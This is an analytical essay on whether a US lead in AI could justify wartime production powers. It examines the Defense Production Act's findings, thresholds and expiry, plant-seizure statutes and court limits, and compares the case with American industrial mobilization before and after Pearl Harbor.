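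Suppose a drone plant costs $400 million and makes 80,000 drones a year, each sold for $5,000 at a profit of $1,250. It would earn $100 million a year and need four years of full orders to recover its cost. If the Pentagon wants the drones only because of a seven-month AI lead, the plant would earn about $58 million before the lead ends, roughly a seventh of its cost, even if it were ready on the first day. No sensible investor would build it without a promise that the orders will continue.

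The government could make that promise by guaranteeing to buy four years of output for $1.6 billion, a small sum beside private spending on AI. But AI might make the design obsolete within a year, leaving the Pentagon committed to 320,000 drones it no longer wants. The government would do better to pay for the factory and order whichever design is best at the time, much as it did with the leased plants of 1940.

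Paying for capacity is also politically difficult, because much of it would stand idle. In 1993, the Pentagon encouraged defense companies to merge because it did not want to pay for half-full factories, though a country needs that spare capacity to expand production suddenly. Little of it remained by 2020. Cancian and colleagues found that replacing the country's stocks of major weapons would have taken an average of 13.8 years at normal production rates and 8.4 years with existing plants running at their surge rates. Trucks and other systems with civilian equivalents would have taken less time than purely military ones. Congress has since considered a reserve of civilian manufacturers that could switch to weapons in a crisis, but Wanek judges the proposed $131 million far too small to make a lasting difference.

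All this refutes the idea that private investors would arm the country unasked, but it is consistent with the case for money over compulsion. If Congress is willing to pay, the government can create the market that investors lack by guaranteeing purchases, and firms would still be free to refuse.

Cases where two buyers want the same scarce item are harder. Suppose a transformer costs $5 million, and a data center that has to wait for it loses $50 million in profit each month. The owner would pay up to ten times the transformer's price to avoid a month's delay. An Army buyer without a priority order would have to outbid the owner. With a priority order, the Army would get the transformer at about its ordinary price, and the owner would bear the loss from the delay. The private boom that makes public money look unnecessary for data centers would therefore also raise the price of equipping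 weapons plants without priority orders.

Even so, outbidding the data center for twenty such transformers would cost about $1 billion, which the Pentagon could afford. If it used compulsion instead, it would do so to save money and time, or to avoid the embarrassment of paying ten times the usual price. Money would fail completely only if nobody could supply the item soon enough or if the owner refused to sell on principle. In the first case, an order might fail too. AI companies seem more likely than transformer makers to refuse on principle.

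### Where the three answers part

Some people believe a peacetime AI lead would be enough to trigger wartime production powers, some believe it would take an attack, and others believe money would be enough without those powers. They disagree about the law, the threat and the politics.

| | A lead is enough | It takes an attack | Money will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal threshold | A presidential finding under the existing Act | New powers that Congress grants in wartime | Funding and contracts |
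| Threat that suffices | A forecast that the lead will bring great military power or will soon end | Violence that Americans expect to be drawn into | Any worry strong enough to justify the spending |
| Political agreement needed | The president and the leaders of a few companies | A public willing to give up civilian goods | A majority in Congress, probably for several years |

The legal evidence is the text of the Act and the conditions attached to each power. If a president can issue priority orders, the third grade of power, in peacetime just by signing a finding, supporters of the attack theory have to show that politics would stop the president, because the law would not. If banning civilian goods or seizing plants would require a new statute, even a president who believed every AI forecast would have to go to Congress.

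Periods when the United States was alarmed but had not been attacked help test whether it would take an attack to trigger wartime production powers. Examples include the months before Pearl Harbor and the periods after the Soviet atomic bomb and Sputnik. In each case, it matters whether the government also told firms what to make or only spent more, since a large budget is equally consistent with the view that money would do instead. The best evidence that a lead is enough would be a country that knew it was ahead and still imposed compulsory orders. Orders that followed the discovery of a rival's advantage would be weaker evidence.

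The most telling evidence about political agreement is what happened when past uses of the Act burdened someone. If firms have sued over peacetime orders, or Congress has narrowed the Act after a president stretched its scope, a president would need broader support than the leaders of a few companies could provide. If firms complied without protest, that would suggest less agreement is enough, but only if the orders were burdensome. Recent subsidies under the Act can show whether Congress will pay for factories in peacetime, which bears on the case that money would be enough without an attack.

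## What the law requires before the powers can be used

A president who wanted to use production powers because of an AI lead would not have to wait for an attack or a declaration of war. Most of the powers in the Defense Production Act don't require a declared emergency either. They usually require a finding, which the president or an official can make without Congress. The law is much stricter about controlling who gets a material throughout the civilian economy, and about taking over plants or fixing prices.

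### What counts as national defense

Nearly every power in the Act has to serve "national defense", so the definition of that term sets the outer limit on their use. According to the Congressional Research Service, the term covers programs for military and energy production or construction, military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign countries, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity". Congress added disaster preparedness in 1994 and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure in 2003.

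The definition doesn't mention war or any particular threat. A program to build military drones is military production whether the United States is ahead of China in AI, level with it or behind, so the president would not have to prove that a lead exists. AI data centers fit less obviously, because they would have to qualify through their power supply, as critical infrastructure, or as an activity directly related to a military program.

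The Act's opening declarations, in the U.S. Code (2023), also cover peacetime. Congress wants defense agencies to assess industry's capacity under both peacetime and emergency conditions. It also says that preparedness requires diverting materials and facilities from ordinary use when defense needs can't otherwise be met in time. In 1955, two years after the fighting in Korea ended, Congress amended the declarations to call for more capacity in advance, so that a full mobilization would take less time. The declarations grant no powers, but they make it hard to argue that Congress meant the Act only for wars.

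In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that presidents of both parties have used an ever-expanding definition of national defense to subsidize favored industries. The objection is stronger against clean energy subsidies than against a drone factory, since even a very narrow definition would include making weapons.

### Information and voluntary agreements

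The Act has two separate provisions for the first grade of power. One of them, section 705, lets the president demand any information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to administer or enforce the Act. The government must first define the purpose of the inquiry and check that no agency already has adequate data. An administration that wanted to know how many drone motors American factories could make would have little trouble meeting these conditions. The maximum fine for refusing to provide the information is $10,000.

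Section 708 lets competing firms make voluntary agreements to plan together under government supervision, and gives them a defense against antitrust suits for what they do under those agreements. The president must first find that existing conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs. The attorney general must also find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose.

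Drone makers could use such an agreement to share a motor design or divide orders. The president would probably struggle to describe an American lead in AI as a direct threat, but a motor shortage that delayed a preparedness program would fit the wording more easily.

### Money, and whether it needs an emergency

Section 303 is the broadest of the Act's financial powers, which make up the second grade. Before signing a contract under it, the president must personally make three findings in writing, with an explanation. As the U.S. Code sets them out, they are:

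- the item is essential to the national defense;
- without the president's action, American industry cannot reasonably be expected to provide the capability in time;
- the proposed action is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to meet the need.

The second finding limits the power where private money is plentiful. That finding would be hard to make for a data center that a technology company already plans to build, and much easier for a drone plant whose only customer is the Pentagon.

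With these findings, the president can promise to buy a factory's output for up to ten years or pay to develop production capacity. The section also specifically allows spending to move emerging technologies from commercial research into defense. It lets the government install its own machines in private factories if the president determines it will aid the national defense. A president could therefore recreate much of the 1940 arrangement of leased plants.

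The wording of section 303 does not require a declared national emergency for purchases and purchase commitments, though law firms' summaries of the Act disagree about whether Title III requires one. The section mentions an emergency only as one of two grounds for waiving its conditions. The other is the president's determination that action is necessary to avert a shortfall that would severely impair national defense capability. President Trump used that language in May 2025 to waive conditions for munitions, missiles and minerals (Bikales, 2025, *Trump issues Defense Production Act waiver for minerals, weapons*). Presidents have invoked the waiver fairly regularly, including for energy projects in April 2026.

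The confusion over whether these powers require a declared emergency may come from the section on loans, which treats emergencies differently. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president must determine that certain conditions exist before lending during a declared emergency. An emergency changes the conditions for lending, but the power to lend, like the others, exists without one.

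Title III sets a $50 million threshold for the combined cost of all actions the government takes under section 303 to correct a single shortfall. If the total would exceed that amount, the president must notify two congressional committees and wait 30 days, and Congress must authorize the larger sum by law. The $400 million drone plant from the earlier example would exceed the threshold even if the government split it into eight $50 million contracts, because they would all address the same shortfall.

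Congress has sometimes set higher limits for particular goods, such as $200 million for radiation-hardened electronics in 2003 and $85 million for high-purity beryllium in 2009. During the pandemic it suspended the waiting period for one year and the requirement for an act of Congress for two. But a president willing to sign a waiver doesn't need these exceptions, so the threshold is a weak barrier to a peacetime buildout, although Congress still has to provide the money.

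Under the $50 million rule for loans and loan guarantees, the president has to notify the committees and wait 30 days, but doesn't need a separate act of Congress. The U.S. Code allows a waiver of these requirements on the same two grounds.

The other figure, $750 million, caps what the Defense Production Act Fund can carry over from year to year. The cap excludes money that Congress appropriated during the year and money the government has committed to contracts. If Congress put $5 billion into an empty fund and the Pentagon committed $3 billion in the same year, the remaining $2 billion would stay in the fund at the end of that year. If it were still uncommitted a year later, $1.25 billion would go back to the Treasury.

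The cap prevents the government from saving up a large reserve to spend when its AI models become more capable than its rivals'. It still allows large programs, and the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion under the Act for fiscal year 2027.

### Priority orders and the civilian market

The third grade, priority orders, has the lightest requirement of any compulsory power in the Act. Section 101(a) lets the president give priority to contracts that he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" and make anyone "he finds to be capable of their performance" accept them, according to the text on FindLaw. The section doesn't require a shortage, a notice to Congress or a declared emergency.

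In practice, the president doesn't have to act, because presidents have delegated this power to federal departments. Regulations list categories of approved military programs, including aircraft, missiles and ammunition. A Pentagon contracting officer can therefore put a DO rating on a drone order as routine paperwork.

The penalties for disobeying a priority order are a fine of up to $10,000, up to one year in prison, or both. The fine alone would mean little to a supplier whose data center customer would lose $50 million a month waiting for a transformer. The possibility of prison and the government's power to seek a court order matter more. Under the Act, a supplier that obeys is not liable if the data center's owner sues over a delay caused by the order.

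For the fourth grade, section 101(a) also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Under section 101(b), the president may not use either section 101(a) power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market without making two more findings. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. The second is that defense needs can't otherwise be met without dislocating normal civilian distribution so much that it causes "appreciable hardship".

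The president can make the hardship finding if the military could get what it needs only by badly disrupting civilian supply, in which case an orderly system of shares might do less harm. The president doesn't have to show that the military would go without. For example, a priority order is enough if the Army needs 200 transformers from one factory. But if it needs half the country's transformer output for two years, hospitals and power companies could be left competing for the rest, and the president could make the finding.

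The Congressional Research Service describes these findings as conditions for using Title I at all, but the statute's text requires them only for controlling the civilian market. The narrower reading fits practice better, since the Pentagon routinely assigns priority ratings to contracts without declaring every part scarce.

Section 101(c) separately allows priority orders and allocations to maximize domestic energy supplies, and it also requires findings about scarcity and need. Because the definition of national defense includes energy production, a president could use this power to move transformers to power plants that serve data centers. This is probably the easiest way to use compulsory powers for the AI buildout, because the president would not have to connect each data center to a weapon.

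The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, the rulebook for Title I, puts further limits on allocation. Officials should use allocation only when priority orders can't meet defense needs or would cause severe and prolonged disruption, and they may not use it to ration goods at the retail level. The rules provide for three kinds of allocation order, which let the government make a firm reserve capacity for rated orders, cap how much of a material may go to a given use, or direct a firm to stop making something. The executive branch wrote these rules and could revise them without a new statute.

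### What the Act no longer gives

In 2009 Congress repealed the Act's four lapsed titles, which had included the power to requisition property. Under Section 104, no part of the Act authorizes wage or price controls unless Congress first passes a joint resolution. People who believe it would take an attack to trigger wartime powers are right, at least about wage and price controls, that a president would need Congress to act.

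Three older statutes still allow the government to seize plants. Under each, the government first places an order that the firm must accept, and it can take possession of the plant if the firm refuses.

The strictest provision, section 82 of title 50, applies only "in time of war". It covers ships and war material of a kind that a firm usually makes or can make (text on Justia). A provision of title 10, the part of the U.S. Code on the armed forces, applies both in wartime and when war is imminent. It descends from section 120 of the National Defense Act of 1916, the power that Roosevelt gave Donald Nelson in January 1942.

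Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 has no such condition, but it does require the president to determine that prompt delivery of certain goods is in the interest of national security. Congress must already have authorized the purchase of those goods exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy program. The government can then place a compulsory order with any plant capable of producing them. If the owner refuses, fails to deliver on time or won't supply the goods at a reasonable price, the president may seize the plant and operate it, with fair compensation.

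Section 18 would therefore allow some peacetime seizures without a new law, contrary to a common claim. The government would first have to order a military product that the factory could make, and the owner would have to fail to supply it, so the president could not use section 18 to seize a car factory just because its floor space would suit a drone line. Robots intended for both soldiers and civilian buyers might not qualify as military products.

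During the Cold War, federal planners also drafted a much broader law, the Defense Resources Act, which would have restored powers such as requisition, rationing and price control. They planned to send it to Congress when a crisis came, and Congress has never enacted it. The planners evidently assumed that legislators would grant such powers quickly in an emergency. That may be a fair assumption after an attack, but it is much riskier if all that has happened is that American AI models are seven months ahead.

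### Acting without clear authority

In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea and steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman did not rely on a statute for the seizure. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

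The majority held that the president's power had to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and it found neither. Two statutes did permit seizures at the time, Title II of the Defense Production Act and section 18, but the government conceded that it had not met their conditions. In 1947, Congress had also considered and rejected a general power to seize plants in labor disputes.

Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which has had the most lasting influence, argued that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. A president who followed section 18 step by step would be in the strongest position. A president who seized a drone plant in peacetime on general claims about national security would have a weaker case than Truman, who acted during a war.

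The major questions doctrine is a newer obstacle. Courts applying it expect clear authorization from Congress before they accept a claim of vast economic or political power, even when a statute's words could be stretched to support it. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not authorize tariffs. The Act lets the president "regulate" imports during a declared emergency, but the majority held that this did not include taxing them. Chief Justice John Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. The three liberal justices in the majority reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation.

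The ruling matters less for priority orders than for new uses of the Act. Section 101(a) expressly lets the president make firms accept defense contracts ahead of others, so it's hard to argue that Congress was unclear. A court might be more skeptical if a president relied on the power to "allocate facilities" to reorganize an entire industry.

The government would have two good replies. First, Section 101(b) plainly provides for control of the civilian market, and Truman's administration rationed industrial materials under the same Act. Second, Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented in the tariff case, argues that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. It is uncertain how a majority of the Court would treat production orders issued for military reasons.

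### One drone program, five demands

Suppose there has been no attack, but a president decides that AI has produced much better designs for drones and military robots, and wants to build them quickly. The administration makes five demands, each more severe than the last.

| Demand | Authority | What the government must find | War or declared emergency required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the drones and pay for new factories | Ordinary contracts; section 303 for the factories | Three written findings by the president; above $50 million, also an act of Congress or a waiver | No |
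| Jump the queue for parts | Section 101(a) | The order is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense | No |
| Take chips from commercial buyers | Section 101(a), plus 101(b) for market-wide control | For market-wide control, the chips are scarce, critical and essential, and defense needs would otherwise cause serious civilian hardship | No |
| Halt car production | Allocation under sections 101(a) and 101(b) | The same two findings, probably for parts or materials that cars use | No |
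| Seize a plant | Section 18 of the Selective Service Act | Prompt delivery of authorized military goods is in the national security interest, and the firm has failed to supply them | No, but the other two seizure statutes require war or, in one case, imminent war |

The Pentagon could start on the first two demands within days if it had the money. The third depends on where the chips are. An American priority order can't bind a factory in Taiwan, but it can require an American company that sells the factory's output to serve the Army before its data center customers.

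Taking chips that a data center already owns would be a requisition, and Congress has repealed that power. The government could perhaps use its allocation power to direct how the data center is used, since the Act covers services and facilities. The plan in *AI 2027* to move computing capacity from trailing companies to the leader would depend on this untested reading of the Act, unless the companies agreed to sell.

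Halting car production would be harder to justify because passenger cars are not essential to national defense. The president would have to make the scarcity finding for something that goes into them, such as electric motors or chips. The administration could then forbid the use of those parts in cars or order car plants to stop production. It would have to show a court that the parts were really scarce, and a general wish to free up factories might not be enough. Of the five demands, this one seems the most vulnerable to a challenge under the major questions doctrine, because it would affect millions of workers and buyers and rest on a chain of inferences.

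Even a successful ban would idle the car plants without converting them. Under the current regulations, a firm may reject a rated order for an item it doesn't supply, so a car maker could turn down a contract for drones. The statute is broader and covers any person the president finds capable of the work. In March 2020, President Trump directed his health secretary to use the Act to make General Motors accept orders for ventilators, which the company had not made before. GM was already preparing to build them with a ventilator company, so the episode doesn't show whether the Act can make an unwilling firm convert its plants.

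A president could combine the powers by banning the cars, offering a generous contract for drones and leaving the owner with few other ways to use the plant. This would be closer to what happened in 1942 than using any single section of the Act. It would also probably start a lawsuit that lasted for much of a seven-month lead.

### The expiry date

Most of these powers are temporary. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025, and after two more extensions it was due to expire on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the date to December 11. Smith (2026) reported in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* that the stopgap spending law signed in early September runs to the same day.

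Negotiators still had no funding deal four days before the deadline, according to Cohen (2026) in *BGOV Budget*. On December 8, House appropriators introduced a new stopgap bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), which would fund the government until March 19, 2027. A new funding date doesn't by itself extend the Act, because section 717 sets the expiry date and Congress has to change it separately. As of December 8, Congress had not enacted any extension past December 11.

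A lapse would end Title III contracting and the Title I powers, including the president's power to place priority orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists four provisions that have no expiry date and would stay in force. They include voluntary agreements, the protection for firms that obey orders, and section 104, which is the barrier to wage and price controls.

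The Act has also lapsed during a military crisis. It expired in October 1990, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait, and Congress did not revive it until August 1991. In January 1991, shortly before the air war began, President George H. W. Bush issued an order that relied on the older statutes instead. The order, as printed in the U.S. Code, treats the existing regulations on priority orders as rules for carrying out section 18, section 82 and the title 10 provisions.

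Priority orders for military goods could probably continue in the same way after December 11, 2026. In peacetime the government would have to rely on section 18, because the other two statutes apply only during war or when war is imminent. None of the three would replace the Act's power to allocate scarce materials across the civilian economy.

### What H.R. 7688 would change

The main proposal for a longer renewal is H.R. 7688, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). It would extend the DPA to September 30, 2031, and is usually described as limiting Title I to emergencies. The Congressional Research Service, for example, writes that the president could invoke Title I only for a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency.

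The bill's text is narrower, because it puts the new condition inside section 101(b), alongside the two findings about scarcity and hardship. Read literally, the condition restricts control of the civilian market, not ordinary priority orders. The broader reading would also stop the Pentagon from rating routine contracts when there is no emergency, which the drafters are unlikely to have wanted. In section 101(a), the bill adds only a small limit on priority orders. It deletes "or appropriate", so the president would have to deem them "necessary".

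For the drone program, the change would therefore matter when the administration tried to take chips from the whole commercial market or halt car production. The president would have to declare a national emergency, because an AI lead is neither a natural disaster nor a public health emergency. That is legally easy, since the National Emergencies Act does not define the term. In August 2023, although there had been no attack, President Biden declared a national emergency over rival countries' progress in AI, advanced chips and quantum technology to restrict American investment in China.

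But Biden's declaration was about a rival's progress. A president who thought the United States was about to lose its lead could copy the wording almost exactly. A president who wanted to exploit a secure lead would have to explain why being ahead was an emergency. Congress could vote to end the declaration, although the president could veto that vote.

The time limit proposed in H.R. 7688 might matter more than the emergency condition. The bill would let the government control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for one year, with an extension of up to 180 days. The ban on civilian car production that began in February 1942 lasted more than three years. Under the bill, it would have ended around the beginning of August 1943, even with the full extension. If converting a car plant to drones took 24 months, the controls that had freed its parts and materials would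 expire about six months before the plant opened.

The bill would make money easier to use. The government would no longer need an act of Congress to exceed the section 303 threshold. It would have to notify the committees when the amount exceeds $100 million, up from $50 million, and would no longer have to wait 30 days. An agency head on the committee that oversees the Act could make the three findings in place of the president, but nobody could waive them, even in an emergency. The carryover cap would rise to $2 billion.

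For a $400 million drone plant, a president now needs three findings and either an act of Congress or a waiver. Under H.R. 7688, an agency head could make the findings, and the government could sign the contract as soon as it had notified Congress, if funds were available. The bill would push a peacetime buildout further toward contracts and subsidies and leave a president less time to stop civilian production.

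## How far the United States mobilized before Pearl Harbor

Before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, the United States government had paid for new arms plants, given defense orders legal priority over civilian ones, ordered cuts in car production and sent the Army to take over an aircraft factory. It halted car production completely eight weeks after the attack. The government therefore used compulsion before the United States entered the war, but Germany and Japan had already attacked other countries, so compulsion may still require a war somewhere.

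### The order in which the powers came

The table pairs each event with the power it brought. Grade 1 is information and voluntary agreements, 2 is public money, 3 is priority orders, 4 is allocation and bans on civilian production, and 5 is seizure and price control.

| Date | Event | Power it brought | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | Growing tension in Europe | Money for a larger Navy; trial orders for weapons | 2 |
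| September 1939 | Germany invades Poland; Roosevelt declares a limited emergency | A larger Army, but almost no new power over industry | None |
| May 1940 | Germany invades France; Roosevelt revives a defense advisory commission | Advice and persuasion | 1 |
| June to August 1940 | France falls | Federal money for plants; a law giving defense orders priority | 2, 3 |
| September 1940 | Congress passes the draft act | Orders that firms must accept, with seizure if they refuse | 3, 5 |
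| January 1941 | Roosevelt creates the Office of Production Management | Coordination, without control of civilian production | 1 |
| March 1941 | Lend-Lease begins; aluminum runs short | Money for allies' weapons; compulsory priority for defense users of aluminum | 2, 3 |
| May 1941 | Roosevelt declares an unlimited emergency | Little practical change | None |
| June 1941 | Workers strike at North American Aviation | Army takeover of the plant | 5 |
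| August to October 1941 | Shortages spread | A duty to accept defense orders; limits on cars, building and copper | 3, 4 |
| January 1942 | Roosevelt creates the War Production Board after Pearl Harbor | A complete halt to civilian car production | 4 |
| March 1942 | Congress passes the Second War Powers Act | Wider legal power over priorities and allocation | 3, 4 |

In 1938, before the war in Europe began, worry alone led Congress to fund rearmament, but not to compel production. It voted $1.1 billion to enlarge the Navy by a fifth and authorized trial orders for weapons. Winchester estimated that one such order let it start full production of the M1 rifle a year sooner, according to Wanek. Of the years covered in this section, 1938 most resembles a peacetime AI lead, because the danger to Americans was still a forecast, although Japan was already fighting China.

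In August 1939, with Roosevelt's permission, the secretary of war appointed a War Resources Board, led by the chairman of US Steel, to review the Industrial Mobilization Plan. An official announced that the board would direct industry in an emergency or war. The board endorsed most of the plan, but Roosevelt disbanded it in November and classified its report. Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (1996) explains that the board had no members from labor or agriculture, and that critics saw the plan as a scheme to drive the country into war. Roosevelt also doubted that Congress would pass the laws the plan required. The limited emergency he had declared on September 8 did not replace those laws, and few firms changed their capacity much that winter.

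The German invasion of western Europe in May 1940 had a much larger effect. Roosevelt revived an advisory commission from the First World War, which didn't require a vote because Congress had never repealed the law that authorized it. The commission had seven members, no chairman and no power to make decisions. But in the second half of 1940 Congress appropriated $10.5 billion for munitions contracts, nine times what the Army and Navy had spent in fiscal year 1937.

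Congress also gave the president two compulsory powers that year. The priorities law of June 1940 let him put defense contracts ahead of commercial ones. Section 9 of the September draft act let him place an order with any firm that could fill it, required the firm to accept, and allowed him to take over its plant if it refused. Roosevelt therefore had strong legal powers over individual firms 15 months before Pearl Harbor.

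Roosevelt was slow to use his powers. He kept the priorities power to himself until October 1940, and until then the military's rating system was voluntary for commercial manufacturers. The advisory commission then gained the authority to impose compulsory controls on the private sector but, Wanek notes, never used it. Wanek attributes the delay to a lack of authority. That explanation fits the mobilization agencies well, but it fits the president less well. He had powers that he chose not to delegate or enforce, so the main obstacle in 1940 seems to have been political.

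In January 1941 Roosevelt gave the commission's production role to a new Office of Production Management. He put William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors, in charge, with the union leader Sidney Hillman as his deputy. The office could coordinate, but for its first eight months it lacked authority to allocate materials to private industry. Gropman finds that even the declaration of an unlimited emergency in May 1941 did not strengthen Knudsen's position.

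### Seizures and shortages

The government used its most severe power, plant seizure, early but narrowly, in response to strikes. In June 1941 the Army took over North American Aviation's plant in Los Angeles during a strike. The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Council of the Office of Production Management* (1946) show that in August the Navy was considering a similar step at the struck Federal Shipbuilding yard in Kearny, New Jersey. The Navy took over the yard later that month.

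Both plants were already making military goods, and the government seized them to restart production that a labor dispute had stopped. The takeovers show that Roosevelt would seize a plant before the country was at war, but they are weak evidence that he would have seized a profitable car factory because its owner preferred to make cars.

Compulsory control of materials developed more gradually, and shortages were the immediate cause. On March 22, 1941, the Office of Production Management required aluminum producers to fill defense orders first and set the sequence for filling the rest. Over the following months it brought copper, steel, nickel, rubber and other materials under similar controls and prohibited some less essential uses.

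In August, according to the minutes, the office adopted a regulation notifying contractors that they had to accept defense orders. But it soon had too many urgent orders for a ranking to be useful. When too many programs held the top rating, A-1, officials created A-1-a above it. When too many programs held A-1-a, officials split the scale into ten steps, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added an AA band on top.

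The new Supply Priorities and Allocations Board, under Donald Nelson, began to concentrate on dividing up supplies instead. On October 9 it stopped nonessential construction, and on October 21 it told manufacturers to stop using copper in almost all civilian products. It also sharply limited refrigerators, vacuum cleaners and metal office furniture. By late November, Roosevelt had issued an order for administering a new statutory power to requisition property.

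These were fourth-grade powers, and the country was not yet at war. The complete ban on the most important consumer product came only after Pearl Harbor, followed by much broader control of the economy. The sequence also suggests how spending can lead to compulsion without a new attack. Large contracts filled the factories and used up the metals, and officials then had to decide who would get less. A military buildout driven by AI could create the same problem if it were large enough. In 1941, though, Congress had voted the money because of wars abroad.

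### What Congress and the public would accept

*Roosevelt Builds the Arsenal* (Correll, 2013) reports that most of the public and both parties in Congress were isolationist in the 1930s. Senator Gerald Nye held 93 hearings on arms makers, whom campaigners blamed for drawing the country into the First World War. The hearings made industry wary. DuPont, which had supplied gunpowder to the Army for 150 years, cut munitions to less than 2 percent of its operations.

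Public opinion shifted after the fall of France, but Roosevelt still had to be careful. During the 1940 election campaign he promised that Americans would not be sent into foreign wars. In December he called the situation "an emergency as serious as war itself" and asked for wartime urgency in the factories, but insisted that he had no plan to send troops to Europe.

Votes in Congress were sometimes very close. In July 1940 the Senate Finance Committee voted 11 to 10 for a tax break that let firms write off the cost of new arms plants over five years, instead of the 16 required before. Congress passed Lend-Lease, which supplied weapons to Britain and other countries without immediate payment, in a split vote in March 1941. On August 12, 1941, with Germany in control of most of Europe and fighting deep inside the Soviet Union, the House passed an extension of the draft by one vote.

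The draft vote is a poor measure of opposition to production controls because it was about keeping men in the Army. That same month, the government made defense orders compulsory and announced a deep cut in car production, neither of which needed a new vote. Once Congress had granted the powers, Roosevelt could probably go further with factories than with soldiers. He was still limited by the burden on ordinary people. Gropman judges that in the summer of 1941 Roosevelt could not yet ask civilians and their suppliers for sacrifices.

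### Negotiating with the car makers

The car industry had what the military needed most, including engineers, machine tools and experience with mass production. It also used 18 percent of the country's steel in 1939. Because its owners preferred to keep selling cars, Knudsen had to bargain with them.

Many of the officials doing the bargaining came from business. Some took a government salary of one dollar a year, and the Office of Production Management let its staff keep their company ties and company pay. Its director of production, John Biggers, told the office that he was still connected with a glass company. These men knew how factories worked and could get executives to a meeting, but they were in a weak position to threaten the industry.

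In January 1941 the office decided not to recommend any general cut in car production for the first half of the year. On April 17 Knudsen met with the manufacturers and proposed a cut of about 20 percent for the model year beginning in August, and they largely agreed. According to the minutes, the resulting quota was 4,224,152 vehicles, down from 5,289,972 the year before. Ford, General Motors and Chrysler accepted cuts of 21.5 percent, medium-sized firms accepted 15 percent, and the smallest were exempt.

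The terms made it easy for the companies to agree. The cut was measured from a year of record production, so they could still build many more cars than after the same cut from an ordinary year. Time's *Autos Quotas in Detroit* predicted little effect on profits, because defense work would replace the lost production and the big manufacturers would have owed the government most of the profit on the lost cars anyway. General Motors already had $725 million in defense contracts. Correll describes the deal as a promise to convert 20 percent of the industry's facilities to defense production, but the minutes record only a reduction in vehicles, which is a weaker commitment.

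The delay before August also gave companies time to work around the limit. As the cuts approached, car makers tried to raise output, and steel companies hurried to supply them despite national shortages.

Leon Henderson, who ran a rival agency for prices and civilian supply, thought the agreement far too weak. In July he announced a compulsory cut of 50 percent without consulting Knudsen's staff. Both agencies claimed the power to limit civilian production, and Roosevelt had to settle the dispute. He moved Henderson's civilian supply work into the Office of Production Management, and Knudsen announced the compulsory cut of 43 percent. According to Gropman, the first cuts in civilian goods took effect on November 30. If that is right, the car makers had been under the compulsory limit for only a week when Japan attacked.

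Knudsen's caution was reasonable. If car production fell before defense work was ready, workers would lose their jobs and might blame the government. His office also didn't know how much the military would need, so it couldn't tell how large a cut was justified. By September 1941, his office was dealing with unemployment in Detroit caused by its own priority rules.

A bigger disagreement was over how much of the car industry could make weapons. Estimates of how much plant capacity could be converted ranged from 15 to 50 percent, with the industry's own at the low end. The car makers argued that tanks and other large equipment needed reinforced buildings and a different factory layout. *The Strange Story of the Reuther Plan* (1942) recounts that Walter Reuther, a leader of the United Automobile Workers, proposed in December 1940 to use Detroit's idle machines for war production.

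A Senate committee later observed that the companies changed their view of what they could convert only after the limits had made car production impossible. Wanek finds no direct evidence that they deliberately misled the government. But a government that depends on voluntary agreement also relies on firms to tell it what they can make, and firms that want to keep their current business have a reason to underestimate that. The draft act's compulsory orders would not have solved this problem, since they covered only goods that a firm could make.

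### What changed within weeks

On the day of the attack, Nelson and other officials agreed that converting the car industry completely was the "first and biggest item" on their agenda. The government banned sales of new cars from the start of January, and the Evening Post's *Turning Over to War* (1942) reported on January 3 that civilian production would end within a few weeks. The next day, Henderson ordered civilian production to halt. Defense Media Network's *Automobile Factories Switched to War Production as America Entered World War II* says Detroit reacted with resignation and some resentment. The industry had expected a ban, but not such a short timetable.

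Bargaining continued even after the United States was at war with Japan and Germany. About 200 executives, union leaders and officials met to plan the conversion, but Time reported that "little was accomplished". More than 400 car dealers complained to the House Small Business Committee, and the government postponed the ban on car production from January 15 to the beginning of February, according to Seton Hall University's *Government Bans U.S. Auto Production* (1942).

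Nelson's order to stop car production came out of the War Production Board's first meeting and let the companies finish their January quotas. The industry's defense work grew by 46 percent in the first two months after the cutoff. That growth is better evidence of faster conversion than defense's share of the industry's work, which reached 95 percent by July but would have risen without any extra weapons once car production stopped.

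Congress strengthened the new system in March 1942 with the Second War Powers Act. *War Production in 1944*, an official report, discusses the act in its coverage of authority for priorities, allocation and requisitioning. The Board also had a larger staff than its predecessors and authority over policy for both the military and private industry. But the argument over speed continued that month, when Reuther and the president of General Motors publicly debated whether the auto industry had converted as fast as it could (*Debate; Reuther Plan*, 1942).

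The change was also economic. Before the war, the Dutch East Indies had supplied 90 percent of America's rubber, and Japan's advance cut off that source. Time pointed out that the car industry was finished unless it converted to munitions, because there was no more rubber. The attack and the Japanese offensive gave car makers a patriotic reason to accept the ban and took away much of the business they would have been protecting, so it is hard to tell how much of their cooperation came from the attack itself. An AI lead would neither give companies that patriotic reason nor take away their business.

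### What the early start was worth

Tank and car production changed sharply around December 1941. The spending figures for 1942 and 1943 are planned amounts, and the other figures are actual.

| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
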